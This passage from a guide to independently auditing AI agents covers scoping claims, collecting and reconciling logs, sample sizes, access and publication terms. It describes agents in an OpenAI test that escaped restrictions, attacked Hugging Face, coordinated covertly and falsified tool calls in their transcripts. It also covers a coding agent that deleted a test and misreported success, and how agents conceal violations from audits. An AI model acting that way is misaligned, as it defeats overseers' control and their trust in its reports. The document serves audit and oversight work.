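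| Agree the claim | The policies in force, and someone who can commit the firm to a wording | The firm can redefine "approved" after seeing the results |
| Obtain the records | A separate export from each writer, including the model provider | Whoever collects the logs can drop the same email from all of them |
| Reconcile them | Shared identifiers, and a record that every action must reach | Unlogged actions stay hidden |
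| Sample runs | The full list of runs, and the contents of any run on it | The auditor can't estimate how common violations are |
| Rerun some | The same model version, harness and saved inputs | The auditor can only guess at causes |
| Question staff | Private interviews with the people who built, ran and supervised the agent | The auditor may misread the records |
| Report | The right to publish, or at least to disclose that the firm withheld something | Readers can't judge how well the evidence supports the findings |

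### Agreeing the claim and its scope

The client wants the auditor to check two claims. The approval claim is that every external email with an attachment met P-7. The summary claim is that fewer than 1% of the agent's runs produced a summary with information the lawyer hadn't asked for. To check either claim, the auditor needs the policy, scope, records and decision rule that Zhao requires. For the summary claim, the auditor also needs a definition of "asked for", preferably with examples, because two reasonable auditors could otherwise judge the same summary differently.

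Claims about the most advanced models are much harder to define. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify, and that nobody has settled how to measure these risks.

The scope can limit an audit as much as the wording. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used a software cache as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers examined the incident at OpenAI's offices. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models,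 and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered. The agreed questions left out how the behavior arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The researchers could establish a good deal about what the agents did, but finding out whether OpenAI has fixed the problem would require a different investigation.

### The information list

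Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and harness code. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. (The word "cognitive" describes observable mistakes and doesn't imply a humanlike mind.)

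They then list the information that could reveal each group of causes. The table condenses their list and adds examples from the document firm.

| Information | Causes it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity logs** | | |
| Standing instructions | System | An instruction to send documents "without delay" |
| User prompts and outside information | Contextual | An ambiguous request, or a hidden line in a file |
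| Logs of harness components | System | A filter that let the hidden line through |
| Reasoning text, outputs and actions | All three | A plan based on a false assumption about the recipient |
| Times, identifiers and other metadata | All three | Two runs that overlapped and shared a draft |
| **System documentation and access** | | |
| Documentation, change logs and harness code | System | An update to the filter the day before |
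| Exact version, settings and access to run the system | All three, mainly by re-creating the incident | The email recurs only with the newer model |
| **Tool information** | | |
| Version, permissions, stored data, state and errors | Contextual | An address book that suggested the wrong contact |

An entry in the middle column means only that the information can help. Reasoning text, for instance, may omit the influence that mattered.

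Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report include a redacted log, the exact model version and a description of the tools. Developers would keep further information for investigators who ask, including complete logs and the state of a tool (for example, an online shopping agent's cart) before, during and after the agent used it.

Some facts may not be in anyone's log. For example, browser snapshots may not show that the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer such details.

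The list suits accidents better than attacks. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to determine what a report on an attacked agent needs. Their requirements add reads and writes to the agent's memory, delegation across trust boundaries, and communication between agents. Suppose an attacker plants a false contact in the document agent's memory in January, and the agent uses it in September. A log of the September run would show the agent following its own notes, so the auditor would need the January entry to find the attack. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could run out before anyone notices a gradual compromise.

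### Obtaining and reconciling the records

The auditor should write the searches and collect each log directly from the team or company that keeps it, because the choice of records can distort an audit even when everyone is honest. Drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, Ezell and Bucknall point out in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* that AI developers often control how evidence about risk reaches outsiders, and may have reasons to conceal or distort it.

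At OpenAI, the researchers began with about 285 transcripts that the company had found by searching for signs of intrusion. These were useful for describing the attack but a poor basis for estimating how many agents had taken part. After the researchers pointed out these limits, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, which returned 1,196 transcripts. Together, the two sets gave METR about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

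The researchers tested whether their collection of agent transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. This resembles checking an agent's log against a second writer's record. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The collection captured a little over 90% of the activity because many transcripts had gaps. A sample of 100 can rule out a large share of missing transcripts but not a small one. If 3% of the messages had no matching transcript, all 100 sampled messages would still match about 5% of the time (0.97^100).

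The message board was also a weaker check than a mail gateway, because the agents might have been able to alter it. By July 19, agents had obtained administrator permissions on the machines that ran it, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. METR considered a significant alteration unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Some learned to make a tool call appear to run one command while it ran another. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained such calls, though the ones it found were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, an auditor has to consider that agents, as well as their operator, may have reasons to falsify the logs. It is safest to copy the records soon after an incident and keep the copies where neither the agents nor the team that runs them can make changes.

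### How many runs to read

A program can match all 400 of the document agent's emails to their grants, so the approval claim needs no sampling. To check the summary claim, someone has to read the runs, and reading 10,000 would be very expensive.

The arithmetic is the same as for reruns. If 1% of runs contain a violation, the auditor has to read 299 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. That is enough to find a violation only if the reader recognizes every one. In earlier tests, language models missed about half of subtly altered logs, so the table also gives the number for a reader who notices only half of the violations.

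| Share of runs with a violation | Runs to read if the reader notices every violation | Runs to read if the reader notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

These numbers apply to a very long list of runs, and a list of 10,000 needs slightly fewer. Real agents can have violation rates in this range. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test it couldn't get to work and then said it had converted the set of tests.

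If the auditor reads 299 runs carefully and finds no violations, this supports the claim that fewer than 1% of runs contain one, but not that none do. Checking that none do requires reading far more runs. If exactly one run in a set of 1,000 contained a violation, the auditor would have to read 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

#### An incomplete list

This arithmetic assumes that the list of runs is complete. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 runs contain a violation, but 80 of them are missing from the list. Only 0.2% of the 9,920 listed runs then contain a violation, so a sample of 299 has a 45% chance of including one instead of 95%. A larger sample would be more likely to include one of the 20 that remain, but no sample from this list could include the other 80. The auditor should therefore compare the list with something the agent's team doesn't control, such as the provider's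 monthly count of requests.

The runs also need to come from the whole year. If a bad update caused all the year's violations on a single day, an auditor who read every run from ten random days would have a 97% chance of missing that day.

#### Using AI to read the logs

Some logs are too long for people to read. Many of the transcripts at OpenAI ran to millions of tokens each, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits. Hall and Thompson (2026) ask in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* how the researchers could know that the agents' reports were truthful.

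METR concedes that it couldn't be sure. Its reading agents overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent's summary of an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project didn't make clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive.

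The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack. A commenter on the LessWrong post of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called this unacceptable if models might be scheming together. METR saw no sign of deliberate deception by the reading agents but says it might have missed it.

A model from another company would reduce this risk. The document firm's auditor could also learn which column of the table applies by planting known violations in some of the sampled runs and counting how many the model finds.

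### When an agent expects an audit

More frequent audits may not catch more violations. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to show why. In the model, an agent chooses whether to break a rule and how much effort to spend on hiding it. The provider chooses how often to audit and how large the sanction is. For an AI agent, the gain from breaking the rule and the sanction can be amounts of reward in training.

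In an invented example, the sanction is 20 points and an audit always detects an open violation. An agent that conceals a violation loses 3 points but reduces the chance of detection to 20%. One agent would gain 4 points from a violation and another would gain 10.

| | 10% of runs audited | 40% of runs audited |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 2 | 8 |
| Expected cost of a concealed violation | 3.4 | 4.6 |
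| Agent that would gain 4 | Violates openly | Complies |
| Agent that would gain 10 | Violates openly | Violates and conceals it |
| Chance of catching an agent that still violates | 10% | 8% |

Quadrupling the number of audits deters one agent, but the other is now harder to catch. An auditor who looked only at the share of violators caught would think the audits had become less useful, even though there are fewer violations.

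Gans and Holden also work out how often a provider must audit to deter an agent completely:

required audit rate = largest value of [(gain − cost of concealment) / chance that an audit detects it] / sanction

For the agent that would gain 10, an open violation gives 10/1 = 10 and a concealed one gives (10 − 3)/0.2 = 35. Dividing the larger number by the sanction of 20 gives 1.75, or 175%, so even auditing every run wouldn't deter this agent. With a sanction of 5,000 points, auditing 0.7% of runs would be enough.

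Rare audits with large sanctions work only if the evidence survives the agent's attempts to conceal it and the agent can't find out in advance which runs the provider will audit. If a violation earned the agent 10 points and erasing all the evidence used up 3, the agent would gain 7 points whatever the sanction or the audit rate. The provider would then have to make the evidence harder to erase or the violation less rewarding.

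The Hugging Face incident fits part of this analysis. Most of the tasks the agents discussed on the board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The worst penalty they expected was disqualification, so they had nothing to lose by cheating, and stopping earned them nothing. Gans and Holden suggest giving agents credit for stopping. The scoring method was also fixed in advance, which made it worth investigating. But the evidence of the main violation survived the tampering attempts that investigators observed.

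The model proves what can happen under its assumptions but doesn't estimate how often it happens. Its weakest point is probably the sanction, because Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change which action an AI agent prefers. The document firm doesn't train the AI model it uses and can't set such penalties anyway. It can still protect the evidence, and the auditor can choose a random sample after the runs have ended, so that neither the agent nor the firm's employees know which runs to clean up.

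### Queries, internals, documents and staff

After reading the sampled runs, the auditor will want to know why some went wrong. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) is the standard argument that auditors need to do more than prompt a model and read its replies. The table compares the main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What may stay unknown |
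|---|---|---|
| Queries | Test the model on chosen prompts and rerun steps with one input changed | Problems that the chosen prompts don't trigger |
| Internals | Examine activations, search efficiently for inputs that cause failures, and retrain a copy to reveal hidden abilities | Whether the company monitors the model and acts on warnings |
| Documents and staff | Learn how the company trained the model, which faults it knew about and who decided what | Whether the model behaves as the company describes |

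Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to the common practice of giving outsiders only the finished model, shortly before release. A model can do damage inside the company before then, much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, and models can recognize that they are being tested. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. It has been preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face incident supports its argument, since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

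According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that finding the root cause of such an incident requires investigators to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. Ideally, someone would also retrain the model without parts of that data to see whether the behavior disappears.

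At OpenAI, METR had transcripts and interviews but couldn't prompt the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the researchers couldn't test their explanations by rerunning the model and had to rely heavily on its reasoning text. The document firm's auditor could face the same problem if the provider retires the model version before the audit begins.

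Interviews can reveal facts that the records in scope don't contain. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had been improvising message boards since at least May 2026, which nobody could have learned from transcripts that began in July. Records can also be confusing without someone to explain them. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and METR thought it referred to a stage of a project until its third visit, when it learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name.

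At the document firm, the auditor should ask the IT team which filters it applied when exporting the gateway's log, and ask Alvarez what the approval page displayed. The answers aren't proof, but the auditor can check many of them, for example by opening the approval page.

### Who pays, who selects and who may publish

An audit is worth little if the audited company controls its result. The usual worry is that payment gives the company that control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepted computing credits from OpenAI but no payment.

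Evaluators that refuse payment still depend on companies to let them in again. METR says it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The document firm's auditor would have less reason to worry if the client chose the auditor, paid a fixed fee and had a contractual right to the records.

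Restrictions on publishing vary widely, even between reviews by the same organization. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published 16 days later, METR also had extensive non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the company's models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. METR had similarly deep access for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a six-week review by another nonprofit, due to start in early December 2026.

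| Review | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, on Anthropic's misalignment risks | The company's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but redacted nothing |
| METR, on AI research at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR could disclose this |
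| METR, on the Hugging Face incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers and six days on site | OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited quotations of raw reasoning to 30 |
| Transluce, on OpenAI's alignment tests | Several models, raw reasoning and selected internal tests, with OpenAI deciding on further requests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

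The review with the worst access had no redactions, probably because it contained little that was secret. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of independence. The evaluators' unmet requests are more informative, and Transluce plans to report them. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body that oversees the company will see the evidence that the public can't.

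#### Levels of assurance

A standard scale would help readers tell a light review from a deep one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AAL-1 is the baseline, and AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

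Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). This won't help the document firm's client much, because the requirement applies to companies that develop frontier models, not to law firms that use them.

Deep access is already possible at more than one company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models. But all four took part in a pilot, and an auditor with a legal mandate may meet less willing companies.

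### Protecting confidential material

The document agent's logs contain many clients' papers, and the client who ordered the audit has no right to read the others' files. The firm could decide access field by field instead of refusing it altogether, which would prevent anyone from checking the claims.

| Field | What the auditor gets | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's address | A code that is the same in all three logs, and a label for internal or external | The auditor can match emails to grants without learning who received them |
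| Attachment's hash, grant identifier and times | The original values | P-7 depends on them |
| Prompts, documents and summaries | The full text of sampled runs, on a computer at the firm that can't copy or send files | The summary claim requires reading them |
| Passwords and access keys | A visible mark where each one was | The auditor can tell a redaction from a missing entry |

A hash chain can complicate redaction. If the firm removes an address from an entry, the auditor can no longer recalculate that entry's hash. The firm can avoid this by hashing each field separately and calculating the entry's hash from the field hashes. It can then replace the address with its hash in the redacted copy, and the auditor can still verify the chain. The firm also has to combine each address with a secret random number before hashing it, or someone could hash likely addresses until one matched. The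 firm has to set up both measures before the agent writes the log.

Secure viewing limits the auditor to the time and equipment that the firm provides. At OpenAI, METR could analyze the transcripts quickly only after the company raised its processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

Another option is secure computation, which lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so the company can't prepare its model for them. At the document firm, secure computation could match the emails to the grants, but someone would still have to read the summaries.

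### Reporting the findings

The auditor's report should describe the access the auditor had as well as the results. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for documenting the conditions of an evaluation. The report should keep some details private. In UK AISI's summary, its Canadian counterpart advises evaluators to state their aims and methods clearly but withhold material such as dangerous biological data or new ways around a model's safeguards.

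Suppose 391 of the 400 emails met P-7, two broke it, and seven are undecidable because part of the grant log is missing. The two violations contradict the approval claim, which covered every email. The client will also want to know how common violations were. Leaving out the seven undecidable emails gives a rate of 2/393, or 0.5%, but all seven might have been violations, so the report should give a range from 0.5% (2/400) to 2.25% (9/400). It should also name the hours missing from the grant log and the team that was supposed to keep the log.
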